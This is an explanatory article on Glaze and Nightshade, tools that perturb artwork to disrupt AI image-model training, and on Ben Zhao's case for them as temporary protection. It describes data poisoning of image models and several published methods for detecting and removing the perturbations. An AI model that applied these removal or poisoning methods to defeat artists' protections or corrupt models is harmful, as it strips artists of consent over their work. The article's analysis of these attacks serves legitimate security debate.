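# Ben Zhao's view of Glaze and Nightshade as temporary protection until the law acts

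## What Glaze and Nightshade do, and what they cannot do

Glaze and Nightshade are free programs that make small changes to digital artwork to disrupt the training of AI image generators. A model trained on the altered pictures learns the wrong artistic style from Glaze or the wrong subject from Nightshade, while people usually notice little or no change. Both tools come from SAND Lab, a University of Chicago research group led by the computer scientists Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng. The lab has described the protection as temporary since it launched Glaze in March 2023, and other researchers later broke it.

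### From Fawkes to Nightshade

Zhao works on the security and privacy of machine learning and joined the Chicago faculty in 2017, according to UChicago News' *Ben Zhao*. Fawkes, an earlier tool from the lab, alters a person's photographs so that they appear highly distorted to facial recognition models, which fail to recognise the person, according to TWIML AI's podcast page *Nightshade*.

In 2022 Kim Van Deun, a Belgian fantasy illustrator, emailed the lab to ask whether Fawkes could protect her art too. In University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*, Zhao recalls his reaction: "Why does art need protection?" Fawkes could not protect her art, but Van Deun told the lab about an online town hall that the Concept Art Association, an American artists' group, was to hold that November. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025) describes the meeting. Greg Rutkowski, an illustrator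 of fantasy games, told the audience that searching for his own name now turned up AI-made imitations. Zhao offered to help and suggested several ideas, including a tool that would turn art into digital junk once it entered a data set, and a way to track how much of an artist's work had gone into a model so that the artist could receive some of the profit. The host, the concept artist Karla Ortiz, wanted any prompt containing her name to produce images of bananas.

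Four months later the lab released Glaze. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes the method and the first tests. Shawn Shan, the lead author, was then a doctoral student in the lab. The Nightshade paper followed in October 2023, and the lab released the program on 18 January 2024, according to the University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* (2024).

Artists took up both tools quickly. Glaze had passed 740,000 downloads by June 2023. By March 2025, Chicago magazine put the count at more than 5 million for Glaze and 2 million for Nightshade. The latest figure is more than 13 million for the two together, across 170 countries, according to LightBox Expo's speaker biography *Ben Y. Zhao*, which was online in August 2026. One artist may account for several downloads.

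### Two ways into a model

Artists' pictures reach image models by two routes, and each tool guards one of them.

A company trains a base model on a vast collection of captioned images that software has copied, or "scraped", from the web. One such collection, LAION-5B, holds 5 billion images from 3 billion web pages, and its compilers did not filter out copyrighted work. In the slides for a conference talk, Shan, Cryan and colleagues count more than 50 paintings by a single artist, Kelly McKernan, in that collection. McKernan had not consented and received no pay or credit. If a base model has trained on enough of an artist's pictures with the artist's name attached, anyone can type the name and get an imitation. Zhao says in University of Chicago Magazine that Midjourney users put Rutkowski's name in prompts up to 150,000 times a month.

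An individual with a home computer can do a different kind of damage by copying a chosen artist's style. The Glaze paper calls this person a "mimic". The mimic takes a base model that someone else has trained and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. Twenty of the artist's pictures can be enough. Fine-tuning took Shan and colleagues 18 minutes on average on a cheap graphics card, whereas training Stable Diffusion, the open model that most mimics use, had cost around $600,000. Fine-tuning also works against artists who are not famous enough for a base model to imitate by name. In the first well-known case, a Reddit user copied the style of the American artist Hollie Mengert and gave the resulting model away. Sites such as CivitAI then grew into marketplaces for such models.

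Glaze defends artists against individuals who fine-tune a model on their work, but it does little about the companies that scraped the pictures in the first place. Chicago magazine reports that the lab soon realised that protecting artists one at a time would not affect the scraping. The lab developed Nightshade to counter those companies.

### How Glaze changes the style

An image generator learns from the features of each training picture rather than its raw pixels. Features are a list of numbers that capture shapes, colours, positions and style, and a component called a feature extractor computes them. Training then links the features to the words of the caption. If an artist's pictures produce the wrong features, the generator links them to the artist's name.

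Fawkes failed on art because an image generator's features contain far more information than a facial recognition model's. A facial recognition model only has to tell people apart, so its features mostly describe identity, and a small change to the pixels can alter them greatly. An image generator has to rebuild the whole picture from its features, so a general-purpose alteration mostly affects objects and layout, which an artist has no need to hide. Shan and colleagues tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on artwork, and both did poorly even with clearly visible changes.

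Glaze therefore has to alter style and leave the rest alone. Since nobody has a mathematical definition of style, the team got round the problem by having a model repaint the picture:

1. Glaze picks a target style. It measures how far the artist's work lies from a list of candidate styles (1,119 of them in the tests), drops the nearest half and the farthest quarter, and chooses at random from what remains.
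2. A style-transfer model repaints the artwork in the target style. The scene stays the same, but it might now look like a Van Gogh in oils.
3. Glaze searches for small pixel changes to the original that move its features towards those of the repainted copy. Because the two pictures show the same scene, nearly all of the change goes into style.
4. The artist posts the altered original online.

The search in the third step solves this problem:

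$$\min_{\delta_x} \; Dist\big(\Phi(x+\delta_x),\, \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big) \quad \text{subject to } |\delta_x| < p$$

Here $x$ is the original artwork and $\delta_x$ is the perturbation, the pixel changes that Glaze adds to it. $T$ is the target style, and $\Omega(x,T)$ is the artwork repainted in that style. $\Phi$ is the feature extractor, so $\Phi(x+\delta_x)$ gives the features of the altered original and $\Phi(\Omega(x,T))$ gives those of the repainted copy. $Dist$ is the distance between the two sets of features. $|\delta_x|$ measures how visible the changes are, on a scale that approximates human perception, and $p$ is the maximum Glaze allows. The team used $p = 0.05$ as its standard setting.

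Glaze can work without shifting an artwork's features all the way to the target style. A generator can produce any blend of two styles, so a partial shift still shows up in its output, often as an awkward mixture such as a realist portrait with Van Gogh's thick brushstrokes. The result is usually too flawed to pass off as the artist's work.

### The first tests of Glaze

The team began with a survey in January 2023 that asked artists what they feared. It received 1,207 responses, nearly all from full-time or part-time artists. Of the artists, 97% expected AI mimicry to reduce some artists' job security, and 88% thought it would discourage new students. Almost a quarter said it had already affected their own job security. More than 95% posted work online, and 53% of those had already removed some of it or posted less, or expected to. Many respondents objected less to AI art itself than to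 having their work taken without permission or payment. One wrote "I would have no problem" if both were in place.

Respondents also judged the tool. Four working artists each lent the team 26 to 34 private pieces, and the team added 30 works by each of 195 historical painters. It fine-tuned two open models on altered and unaltered versions of 80% of each artist's pictures, then had the models produce new images in that artist's style. For a sample of 13 artists, respondents saw four originals beside four imitations and rated the protection on a five-point scale. The table gives the share who rated the protection successful or very successful, so a low number means the imitation worked.

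| Model and artists imitated | Without Glaze | With Glaze |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, working artists | 4.6% | 94.3% |
| Stable Diffusion, historical artists | 4.2% | 93.3% |
| DALL·E-mega, working artists | 31.9% | 97.4% |
| DALL·E-mega, historical artists | 29.8% | 96.8% |

The scale counted any ugly imitation as protection, even though DALL·E-mega, the weaker model, often failed to imitate artists even when Glaze wasn't used. This is a fair test of what an artist cares about, but a looser one than asking whether the model had failed to learn the style. The raters were also recruited through professional artists' networks, and most already worried about mimicry. However, an automatic check supported their ratings. A classifier placed 96% of Stable Diffusion's imitations of Glazed work outside the artist's genre, compared with about 2% for unprotected work.

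Protection weakened only a little under harder conditions. When artists could treat only a quarter of the pictures the mimic used, 87.2% of raters still called it successful. That share stayed above 90% when the mimic's model used a different feature extractor from the artist's copy of Glaze, and above 85% when the team tried the attacks on its own tool that it could think of in 2023: added noise, compression and retraining.

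### How Nightshade changes the subject

Nightshade is a form of data poisoning, in which someone plants altered examples in training data to make a model misbehave. In *Meet Nightshade*, an interview with Keegan (2023), Shan began with a crude version, in which someone posts pictures of cats with the caption "a picture of a dog". With enough of these, a model will start to confuse the two, but any filter that compares pictures with captions can remove them. Nightshade keeps the caption correct and alters the picture, so that it still looks like a cat to a person but has the features of a dog. A model trained on many such pictures learns to draw a dog when a user asks for a cat.

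Nightshade searches for pixel changes much as Glaze does, but uses a picture of some other subject in place of the repainted copy. It helps if everyone disguises a given subject as the same other subject. In the example from the University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide*, all pictures of cars should look like cows to a model. Nightshade poisons one subject per picture, so the artist has to confirm a single tag, such as "car", and should put that word in the caption or near the image.

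Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) showed in *Nightshade* that an attacker can poison a single concept in an image model with relatively few images. The model may train on billions of images, but typically only thousands of them relate to any one concept, and the attack has to outweigh only those. Security researchers had assumed such models were too big to poison, since earlier attacks needed close to 20% of the training set. The team tested the attack on four image models and 121 concepts. In SDXL, then the newest version of Stable Diffusion, fewer than 100 poisoned images were enough to control what the model drew for one prompt. The effect also spread to related concepts, and when the team poisoned 250 concepts in one model, its output in general got worse. According to University of Chicago Magazine, Zhao has since told an audience that after 500 poisoned prompts a model produces little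 but random pixels.

In these experiments the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. For the poison to work outside the lab, an artist has to post the picture, a scraper has to collect it, and a company has to train on it without filtering it out. Shan accepted that companies might detect the altered images or train models to resist them, and said the companies disclose too little for the lab to know. He counted detection as a partial win, because a company that discards a picture doesn't train on it. The user guide nonetheless advises artists not to label their images as Nightshaded, because a label would make them easy to filter out.

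Nightshade does not protect an artist's style from mimicry. The lab tells artists at risk of mimicry not to post work treated only with Nightshade, and to apply Nightshade before Glaze if they use both. The two tools interfere with each other somewhat, and using both can leave more visible marks.

### Limits that the makers state

Neither tool can alter a picture that someone has already scraped. Shan confirmed this for Nightshade when Keegan asked. With Glaze, this mainly affects established artists, whose style has settled and whose older work mimics have long since downloaded. New work can dilute the old, but only for artists who produce a lot of it. About 40% of artists with work online expected to add more than a quarter of their existing total each year.

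Glaze also gives little or no protection to styles that a base model can already imitate. The lab's University of Chicago page about Glaze lists impressionism, Van Gogh and popular kinds of anime as examples. The 93% success rate for historical painters, including Van Gogh, comes from a test in which the mimic fine-tuned a model on Glazed copies. Anyone who wants a fake Van Gogh can skip that step and prompt the base model for one.

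The changes are sometimes visible. They show most on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, which particularly affects cartoonists, although the lab says version 2.0 reduced the problem considerably. Stronger settings generally protect better but are easier to see. In the 2023 survey, over 92% of artists were willing to post work at the standard setting, and about a third would have accepted changes four times as large, which anyone could see. Mignon Zakuga, an illustrator who uses both tools, calls the marks a "necessary sacrifice" in Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*.

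Both tools also take time to run. In the paper's tests, Glaze took just over a minute per picture on a powerful graphics card and about seven minutes on an ordinary processor. Nightshade is slower. According to the user guide, a 20-minute job can take as long as five hours on a machine without a suitable graphics card if other large programs are open. After the launch, the lab found that few artists owned such a card and that many worked on tablets or phones. In August 2023 it opened WebGlaze, which runs Glaze on rented servers at the lab's expense. WebGlaze is free but by invitation only, and artists who use generative AI cannot join.

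## Zhao's case for temporary protection, from 2023 to 2026

Zhao released Glaze knowing that someone would probably break it. His case for releasing it anyway, put together from his interviews, has four premises:

1. AI image generators are already costing artists work and income.
2. Laws that could stop this will take years to arrive.
3. Nobody can build a technical protection that lasts for ever.
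4. A protection that holds for a while, or that costs a lot to remove, prevents some losses in the meantime.

If all four are true, artists are better off with a temporary tool than with nothing until the law changes. The argument holds even if Glaze does not stop every mimic.

### The four premises

The evidence for the first premise is mostly testimony. Rutkowski told the New York Times in February 2023 that he was getting far fewer requests for book covers from first-time authors (Hill, *This tool could protect artists from AI-generated art that steals their style*). In the same article, Zhao described artists' "fear of feeding this monster that becomes more and more like them". Most artists find customers by posting pictures online, so those who stop posting also lose business. Zhao told the Chicago broadcaster WTTW that art students were dropping out because they saw no future in the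 profession. Neither interview includes a figure for the lost work, but the lab's survey of 1,207 respondents was consistent with their accounts.

The lawsuit that Ortiz and two other artists filed against Stability AI and other companies in January 2023 illustrates the second premise. Chicago magazine still listed the case as pending in March 2025. On its University of Chicago page about Glaze, the lab gives another reason not to wait: the law "might be too late" to save the human artist community. Artists who leave the profession before a court rules may not come back.

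Zhao's argument also assumes that the law will favour artists when it acts, which was uncertain from the start. Jeanne Fromer, a law professor at New York University, told Hill that the AI companies might have a strong defence under fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. If the companies win on that point, Glaze will be the only protection artists have, rather than a temporary measure until the law protects them.

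Zhao explained the third premise most fully to TechCrunch in March 2023. Glaze exploits the difference between how people see a picture and how models process it. Researchers had spent almost ten years trying to protect models against inputs that exploit this gap, with little success, and Zhao thought the gap might be unavoidable. Glaze is technically an attack on the model that trains on the picture, so anyone who wants to remove it has to defend the model, which is usually harder than attacking it. Zhao still said it was "always possible" that someone would find a way to remove Glaze. He did not know how long that would take, but in past research it had taken a year or sometimes more. He expected that his team could respond with new versions.

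An artist can use a new version of Glaze on future pictures, but it does not help those already in circulation, because copies that mimics have saved keep the old perturbation. The lab acknowledges this on its website, where it warns that a future algorithm could leave "previously protected art vulnerable".

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which Zhao defended by telling TechCrunch that he hoped any countermeasure would be too expensive to use on a large scale. A mimic would have to clean each picture separately to get enough to train on, and most would decide it wasn't worth the computing time. The aim was to "raise the bar so high" that they would "find it easier to go do something else". Even reducing some of the mimicry of the most popular artists would be "a positive outcome", he said.

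This reasoning applies better to people at home than to companies, since a company with enough money could pay for the computing. Zhao hoped that concern for their reputation would keep large firms from trying to get round Glaze. He thought most people would see that copying an individual artist's style without permission or payment was wrong, and would judge a company that developed a way round Glaze accordingly. The cost argument also depends on nobody publishing a removal method that is cheap and easy to run, because one such program would lower the cost for every mimic.

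### The launch, February and March 2023

Zhao and his team described Glaze as a stopgap before anyone outside the lab could download it. In mid-February 2023 he told Hill, "We're pragmatists." He expected a "likely long delay before law and regulations and policies catch up" and said Glaze was meant "to fill that void." The team also admitted to her that the tool did not guarantee protection and that determined mimics might develop countermeasures.

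WTTW interviewed him the same week and paraphrased him as saying that Glaze is not a permanent fix because AI keeps improving. He said Glaze would "raise the bar and make it significantly more difficult" to copy an artist. According to the report, he believed a longer-term solution would need changes in policy and regulation, and legal action.

The lab released Glaze on 15 March. Twelve days later, Agence France-Presse's *'Glaze' software aims to protect art from copycat AI* (2023) reported that the team hoped Glaze and similar projects would protect artists at least until laws or regulations were in place. The team conceded that the tool was not a complete solution. Shan told the agency that AI was developing too fast and needed "some guardrails or regulations", and that the lab's goal was "to push back from a technical standpoint".

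The lab now states this most bluntly on its website: "Unfortunately, Glaze is not a permanent solution against AI mimicry." It calls Glaze "a necessary first step" and hopes that Glaze and its successors will protect artists "while longer term (legal, regulatory) efforts take hold". The page also discusses attacks from late 2023 and June 2024, so the lab has edited it since the launch, and the page alone cannot prove what the lab said in March 2023. The news agency's report is better evidence, since it dates from that month and contains both the denial that Glaze is a panacea and the hope of holding out until the law arrives. The first of the two attacks came out more than eight months later, so the lab did not adopt the stopgap framing in response to criticism.

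Zhao made bolder claims alongside these warnings. He told TechCrunch that the large majority of artists could use Glaze, continue their careers and "avoid most of the impact" of mimicry. He also said that even a small share of glazed pictures in a model's training data would weaken its imitations to some degree. He was more cautious about simple styles such as architectural sketches, which have few places to hide Glaze's changes.

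The phrase "buy time" comes from journalists. TechCrunch's reporter wrote in March 2023 that Glaze could buy time for lawmakers, and later coverage described tools that "buy artists some time". Zhao called this time "an opportunity" for society to decide what permissions should apply to online content. He thought it unlikely that anyone would order companies to destroy the models they had already trained, and hoped for rules for future models.

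### Nightshade and the price of unlicensed training

With Glaze, Zhao had relied on cost to discourage individuals and on reputation to restrain companies. With Nightshade, the lab also aimed to impose a cost on companies. In October 2023 MIT Technology Review reported that he hoped Nightshade would shift power back towards artists by strongly deterring companies from ignoring their copyright.

In an interview with the art magazine Hyperallergic, quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, Zhao said a deterrent was needed because companies had "very little incentive" to change and behaved as if everything "under the sun" belonged to them. He said Nightshade would give them "a little bit more nudge towards the ethical front".

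The argument is that Nightshade can make scraping pictures from the web more expensive than licensing them. Scraping costs a company almost nothing, while licensing requires it to find the artists, negotiate and pay. As long as scraping is free of risk, a company that cares only about cost will scrape. If some of the scraped pictures are poisoned, the company has to detect and remove them or accept a worse model. That cost rises as more artists use Nightshade, and at some point licensing becomes cheaper. The lab described its goal as making licensing "a viable alternative". When the lab released the program in January 2024, Breen wrote in *This Free Tool 'Poisons' AI Models* that the aim was to make training on unlicensed data more expensive and encourage developers to seek licences.

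Large-scale licensing was plausible. Raymond Ku, a copyright scholar at Case Western Reserve University, told Hill in February 2023 that image generators would eventually move to private contracts that paid artists something. Hill compared this to how streaming services pay musicians and suggested that the sums might be nominal. Nightshade might bring about such contracts sooner, but it does not determine how much artists would be paid.

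Zhao compared Nightshade to putting hot sauce in your lunch because a colleague keeps stealing it from the office fridge. The owner does not have to catch the thief or wait for the manager to write a policy, and nobody who leaves the lunch alone gets hurt. The comparison also answers critics who, according to Breen's headline, called Nightshade akin to illegal hacking, since the company suffers only if it takes the picture. But it treats scraping as theft, which the companies were disputing in court. It also makes the deterrent look quicker than it is, because one bite of hot sauce can warn a thief, whereas a model has to train on many poisoned pictures of the same subject before it goes wrong.

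A company can also respond to poisoned data without paying anyone. Michigan Public (2023) reported in November that Zhao hoped companies would have to go back to older versions of their models or stop using artists' work. Either would spare artists further unwanted training, though the older models would still contain the work that companies had already taken. Nightshade can therefore get companies to leave artists alone without producing a market in licences.

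In the same interview Zhao said he wanted a world in which AI has "ethical boundaries that are enforced by tools". This goes further than his position in February, when he described Glaze as filling a gap until the law caught up. A tool that makes unlicensed training unprofitable would protect artists even if the law never changed or the courts decided that training was fair use. In an undated interview with the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, he called Nightshade an "offensive deterrent" and the two tools together "a comprehensive arsenal". But Nightshade depends even more than Glaze on the third premise, because a company that trains on billions of pictures has far more reason to develop a cheap filter than a hobbyist who wants to copy one illustrator.

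### After the attacks, 2024 and 2025

Zhao told TechCrunch at the launch that people would call the contest "a sort of 'cat and mouse' game", and that he hoped each round would be "reasonably long". The rounds were fairly short. The lab lists two attacks. Researchers published the first about nine months after the launch and the second, which was more effective, after fifteen. The lab then released version 2.1 of Glaze to resist the second attack. The timing was close to the year or so that Zhao had expected, and he continued to describe security as a cat-and-mouse game.

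The lab had also tried to slow its opponents by keeping Glaze's code private, though the program is free. According to the University of Chicago page, withholding the code is meant to "raise the bar" for attacks designed specifically against Glaze.

In July 2025, after more researchers had broken the tools, Shan, who had led the development of both, called them a "temporary solution" and said "It's a deterrent." These remarks are sometimes misattributed to Zhao. They match two arguments that the lab had been making since 2023. The first repeats what the team said about Glaze at its launch, and the second applies Nightshade's purpose to both tools. A deterrent can still work after someone has found a way around it, as long as removing the protection is more trouble than asking the artist.

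Outside experts agreed that the protection would not last, and Scientific American reports their warning that such tools are no long-term solution for protecting livelihoods. The lab and these experts disagree less about how long the tools will work than about how much that time is worth to artists.

By 2025 Zhao was also arguing that AI companies had their own interest in keeping artists at work. "AI really depends on the future of human artists," he told Chicago magazine, and it was "destroying the pipeline" that it relied on. Models learn from human pictures, so companies that drive artists out of the profession will eventually run short of new pictures to train on. This gives companies a reason to pay artists even without data poisoning or court rulings. The reason is weak for any single company, however, because its competitors would share the benefit of supporting artists but not the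 cost of its licences.

### From protecting art to identifying it, 2025 and 2026

Zhao's more recent work is based on a different hope, that people will choose human art if they can recognise it. According to University of Chicago Magazine, he predicted at a University of Chicago fan convention that people would soon turn down AI images and say, "Give me the real thing." But he had told Chicago magazine that the average person can hardly tell human art from AI art. His team was already developing a way to prove cryptographically that a person had made a picture.

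Music raised the same problem. On a family holiday in Italy, Zhao heard songs he liked on the radio. He downloaded them when he got home and found that AI had generated them. This prompted him to push for a detector, according to Lovelace (2026) in *Creators' hero unveils ethical tech venture in fight to preserve human creativity*. The University of Chicago's *Unmasking AI Music* reports that his lab then found that AI accounted for close to half of the new songs released each week, and that even professional musicians did only slightly better than chance at identifying them. The French streaming service Deezer told Lovelace that it received nearly 75,000 AI tracks a day, or 44% of its uploads, but that these made up only 1% to 3% of listening.

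The detector, Quicksilver, came out in April 2026. It runs on the listener's computer and looks for faint traces that two popular music generators, Suno and Udio, leave in the sound. It is meant to help listeners who want to support human musicians find them, but it doesn't stop companies from training on musicians' songs. Quicksilver is likely to need constant updating. The lab says it is working to keep up with newer music generators, much as it has had to update Glaze to resist new attacks.

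Quicksilver is the first product of ETCH (Ethical Technology and Computing for Humanity), a nonprofit that Zhao founded with Zheng and announced in December 2025. He told Lovelace that a desperate race for profit caused much of the harm from AI, and he wanted to protect human creativity, "not profit from its adversity". The tools will stay free for individual artists, but he is considering charging companies for licences to fund the work. A stopgap that has to last for years needs steady funding, and until now research grants have paid for Glaze.

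Glaze and Nightshade were meant to offer protection until the law acted, and Zhao has also become more directly involved in the legal process. In December 2025 he testified at a hearing on AI and copyright, and the California State Assembly's agenda listed him under "Innovative Policy Solutions". He wrote on The Glaze Project's Bluesky account that he had used working code to show that data privacy is "possible at scale". According to his LightBox Expo biography, he also advises state legislators in California and Illinois and serves as a technical expert in several class actions over AI.

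In an undated interview in *Protecting Artists from AI*, Zhao told Dang that he had seen people with 20 or 30 years in art "now driving Ubers to feed their families". He said that artists write to him every day to tell him they can post their work again. "It's never enough," he added. "There's always one more artist waiting to be protected." He meant that many artists still need help, not that the tools have failed. The interview repeats the first and last premises of his original case, that artists are losing their living now and that each one the tools help is a gain.

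Zhao has continued to work on image protection. LightBox Expo credits his team with another tool, Hemlock, and Shan and colleagues were still offering Glaze, then at version 2.2, in November 2026. IEEE announced that Zhao would give a talk in Chicago in September 2026, *Protecting Human Creators from Generative AI: Experience, Surprises and Ongoing Challenges*, on lessons from four years of work with artists, legislators, unions and lawyers.

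## The case that breakable protection misleads artists, and Zhao's reply

Zhao's argument assumes that a protection which later breaks has still done some good and no harm. Several security researchers dispute this. They argue that a breakable tool encourages artists to post work they would otherwise have kept offline, and that no update can protect copies people have already made.

### Why the artist is at a disadvantage

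*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) made this argument about Fawkes, the lab's earlier tool, and its rival LowKey almost two years before the lab released Glaze. A person has to alter a photograph before posting it, but a company that copies the photograph can decide later how to train on it. The alteration therefore has to fool every model anyone builds from then on, while the company needs only one model that the alteration doesn't fool.

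The company can keep the photographs until a newer model can recognise the people in them, without studying the tool at all. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and failed against MagFace, a facial recognition model from the following March. A company that doesn't want to wait can run the tool on its own photographs and train a model to ignore the alterations. The researchers tried this on over 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. Before the extra training, the model's error rate was 55% to 77% for people who had used the tools, compared with 8% for everyone else. Afterwards, the model recognised the people who had used the tools as well as it did the average person. The researchers also trained a detector that missed about one altered photograph in 500.

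Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that there could be no arms race, because a better tool always comes too late to protect the pictures a company already has. They saw legislation as the only hope. Zhao's lab accepts much of this and cites their paper on its University of Chicago page about Glaze. The two groups disagree about what people should do in the meantime. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues thought Fawkes had left some people worse off, because those careful enough to keep their photographs off the internet might now post them.

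### Attacks and replies in 2023 and 2024

Cao, Wang and colleagues described the first known attack on Glaze in their 2023 paper *IMPRESS*. An image generator can normally reproduce a picture almost unchanged, but they noticed that a Glazed picture came out different. Their program uses this difference to work out a cleaned version.

They tested it on painters from the WikiArt collection, using their own reproduction of Glaze. For each painter, they fine-tuned a model on 24 works and had it generate new images in that painter's style. They then ran two automatic classifiers on the results and counted an imitation as successful if the painter's genre was among a classifier's top three predictions.

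| Pictures used for fine-tuning | Success, first classifier | Success, second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 90.8% | 95.4% |
| Glazed | 42.5% | 42.9% |
| Glazed, then cleaned | 87.0% | 82.3% |

Cao and colleagues also modified Glaze to resist their method. Cleaning still brought the first classifier's figure back up to 81.9%.

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that the lab had two objections to the study. Cao's team had relied on automatic scores instead of asking people, and the method did little against artists whom the base model didn't already know. The second objection matters more, because a base model that has already learned a famous painter's style can fill in whatever the cleaned pictures lack, and most artists who use Glaze are not famous painters.

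Hönig and colleagues designed their own study to meet both objections. They tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on five historical artists and five contemporary ones whose work was unlikely to appear much in the base model's training data. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 18 protected pictures and generated images for 10 prompts. Crowd workers compared each image with one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected work and chose the better one. They would choose the image based on protected art about half the time if a tool gave no protection, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

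For Glaze, they chose it 30% of the time even when the researchers didn't try to remove the protection and only used a common fine-tuning program that differed slightly from the lab's. The researchers calculated that the lab's own 2023 results implied 10% at most. The most effective removal attack, "noisy upscaling", uses an ordinary image-enhancing model to repaint much of a picture's fine detail. It raised the median to about 40%. For most of the artists, a mimic who tried four methods and kept the best result for each prompt did as well as one with unprotected pictures. Noisy upscaling also worked about equally well on historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), so the lab's main objection to IMPRESS did not apply to it.

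The study covered only ten artists, and some kept much stronger protection than others. The crowd workers were not art experts, although the same is true of many people who buy digital art. The attack's components existed before Glaze did, which is the more serious finding for Zhao's argument and the reason Hönig and colleagues call such protections "broken from day one". Zhao had expected Glaze to hold for perhaps a year. If Hönig and colleagues are right, a mimic with modest skills could have beaten it at launch, though nobody knows how many did.

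Zhao's lab replied in a note released with Glaze 2.1 in June 2024. The lab thanked the researchers and confirmed that noisy upscaling had "significant impact" on version 1 and "some impact" on version 2.0. But it argued that the attack also damages the art, because repainting a picture to remove Glaze discards some of the artist's own pixels, and with them the details of style that a mimic wants to copy. The lab found the damage worst in faces, textured art and high-contrast work. Smooth, flat-coloured art loses less and is therefore easier to clean. Cartoonists thus get less protection, even though Glaze's marks are most visible on their work.

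The lab's evidence of damage came at first from its own version of the attack. After Hönig's team shared their code, the lab updated the note to acknowledge that the original attack produced better pictures. The crowd workers had also judged image quality separately from style, with very similar results. The lab said version 2.1 gave stronger protection than earlier versions, but it supported this with sample images, not a new user study.

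In the note, the lab also disputes what it calls the paper's key message, that nobody should develop or release tools that might break and that "imperfect protection is worse than no protection at all". The second part is a fair summary, since Hönig and colleagues do argue that having no tools is "preferable to having *insecure* ones", because artists may wrongly believe it is safe to release their work. The first part overstates their position. They call for other kinds of protection, including non-technical ones, and want developers to be exceptionally confident in a tool that the press has publicised widely. They were also criticising tools that simple methods could already beat, whereas the lab mostly defends tools that might break one day.

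Zhao's lab defends Glaze by comparing it to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful even though none is future-proof. The comparison works for pictures an artist has yet to post, but less well for those already in circulation. An update to a spam filter protects the same inbox the next day, and the owner can see which messages got through. An artist cannot update a copy on a mimic's computer and usually cannot tell whether Glaze worked on it.

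### Easier removal in 2025 and 2026

An attack on Nightshade followed in August 2025, when *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presented a program that detects altered pictures and removes the alteration. Anyone can download the lab's tools, so the team could produce as many altered pictures as it needed to train a model to recognise the traces. LightShed identified 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. It also worked on Glaze, and a single model could recognise the alterations of several tools. Keeping Glaze's code private does little to prevent this kind of attack, which needs only the pictures that Glaze produces.

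At a detection rate of 99.98%, LightShed misses one poisoned picture in 5,000. The lab needed roughly 100 poisoned pictures of the same subject to control one prompt in SDXL, so a company would have to scrape about 500,000 of them for that many to get through. The rate might be lower outside the laboratory, but it would have to fall a long way before Nightshade became a threat again. LightShed also undermines Shan's argument that detection is a partial win for the artist, since a company with a removal tool can clean a poisoned picture and train on it instead of discarding it.

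In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) help to explain why detection is so easy. They found that the changes Glaze and Nightshade make to a picture form regular patterns that follow its content. Using several protections on one picture made these patterns easier to detect. This creates a dilemma for artists at risk of mimicry, because the lab tells them not to post work treated with Nightshade alone.

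LightShed has limits too. It learns from examples of known tools, and the 99.98% measures how well it finds Nightshade pictures, not how well a model can learn from them after cleaning. Its makers release the code only on request for research, according to the LightShed project page. Their conclusion also differs from that of Hönig and colleagues. Although TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) repeats the charge that the tools offer "a false sense of protection", the team told the University of Cambridge that it wanted better tools. Team member Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi called the work "a chance to co-evolve defenses".

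Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) showed in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* that mimics no longer need a specialised program, because ordinary image-editing models can remove many kinds of protection without any knowledge of how it works. They tested six schemes in eight case studies, and in a user study on Mist their method did significantly better than LightShed. Larger and newer models removed protection better, so protection is likely to weaken as image models improve, even if nobody is trying to break it. Withdrawing the protective tools from public download would not prevent removal, because attackers can train a cleaning model entirely on unprotected pictures, as *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) points out.

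These results weaken the part of Zhao's case that depends on cost, because Pleimling and colleagues describe a method that a "low-skilled attacker" can easily use. When the team rebuilt two protection schemes to resist the method, it still removed the protection. The team sees more promise in altering a picture's broad features instead of its fine detail, but the one scheme of this kind that it examined failed against even simpler attacks.

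Zhao does not appear to have published a direct reply to LightShed. The closest his team has come is Shan's remark in July 2025 that the tools are a deterrent. In July 2026 the lab's University of Chicago page about Glaze still did not list LightShed among the known attacks. Version 2.2 of Glaze added support for newer graphics cards, according to Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, but version 2.1 is still the latest that the lab describes as resisting an attack.

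### Does re-glazing help?

The lab expects artists to "update their tools and re-glaze their images as needed". Re-glazing replaces the picture on an artist's own website, but not the copies other people have saved.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested something similar with Fawkes. The updated version fooled one facial recognition model every time if a person had used it on all their photographs, but the model's error rate was only 6% if half the photographs still carried the older version's changes. A single unaltered photograph among the altered ones was also enough to defeat the tools.

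Glaze holds up better when the mimic uses a mixture of protected and unprotected pictures. In the lab's 2023 tests, most raters still judged it successful when three-quarters of the mimic's pictures had no protection. However, a mimic who has both old and new pictures can leave out the new ones, and 20 old ones may be enough. Re-glazing is more useful against a mimic who later downloads whatever is then on the artist's website, provided the new version resists the methods in use at that time. Hönig and colleagues point out that even that mimic might find the older versions in an internet archive.

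Artists who are just starting out or whose style is changing therefore have the most to gain from updates. An illustrator's work may look quite different after ten years, whereas a facial recognition model that has learned someone's face at 20 can still recognise it at 30.

### Do artists understand the risk?

In its note on Glaze 2.1, the lab asserts that "most/all artists" know they are in an ongoing battle, and suggests that the critics underestimate artists' resilience. Hönig and colleagues fear that heavy press attention has led artists to believe the tools work, but neither side measured what artists believe.

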